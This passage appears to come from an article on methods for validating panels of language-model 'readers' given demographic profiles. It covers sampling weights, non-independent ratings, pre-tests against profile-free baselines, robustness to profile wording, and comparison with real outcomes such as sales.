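All of this assumes that the rated texts are a random sample of the collection and the raters a random sample of the group. If some texts or people were more likely to be chosen, the researcher has to know by how much and weight the ratings accordingly. A sample of mostly borderline comments, like the one Pei and Jurgens built, would mainly measure the model's error on borderline comments, which may be quite different from its error on ordinary ones.

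The standard error calculation also treats the 200 ratings as independent. Ten people who rate 20 comments each provide less information than 200 people who rate one each, because a strict rater is strict every time. Each group needs its own human sample, because the model's error for White readers can't be used to correct an estimate for Black readers. The correction applies to the average of the collection, so it doesn't show which individual comments the model got wrong.

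### A test to run before relying on a panel

A short test on texts like those the panel will judge can show whether its reader profiles are useful. The same model should first rate the texts without a profile. If those ratings are as accurate as the ones made with profiles, the profiles are unnecessary. The researcher should choose the measure of accuracy in advance, because in the Colgate-Palmolive surveys profiles greatly improved the ranking of products but made the distribution of answers less accurate.

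The test should also include real readers from every group that the panel is meant to represent. It should check how close the model is to each group and whether the simulated differences between groups match the real ones. If ratings have a standard deviation of .30, the difference between the means of two groups with 200 independent ratings each has a standard error of .03. That is small enough to detect the gap of .07 between Black and White annotators on offensiveness, but not the gap of .03 on politeness.

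Researchers should test each profile in several wordings, including some that reorder the facts. Format affected the results in tests by Lutz and colleagues, but Hu and Collier found that accuracy stayed stable when they reordered or paraphrased their profiles, so researchers have to check this for their own model and task. Running one wording several times shows how much of the variation is random. If the winning headline or the stricter group changes between wordings, the panel can't support a conclusion on that question.

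Finally, the researcher should compare the panel's answers with the outcome that the decision depends on. That outcome is what people say for an opinion survey, clicks for a headline, and sales for a product. The Colgate-Palmolive study didn't measure sales. A company could show a few versions to real customers, record what they buy, and check whether the panel would have picked the version that sold best.
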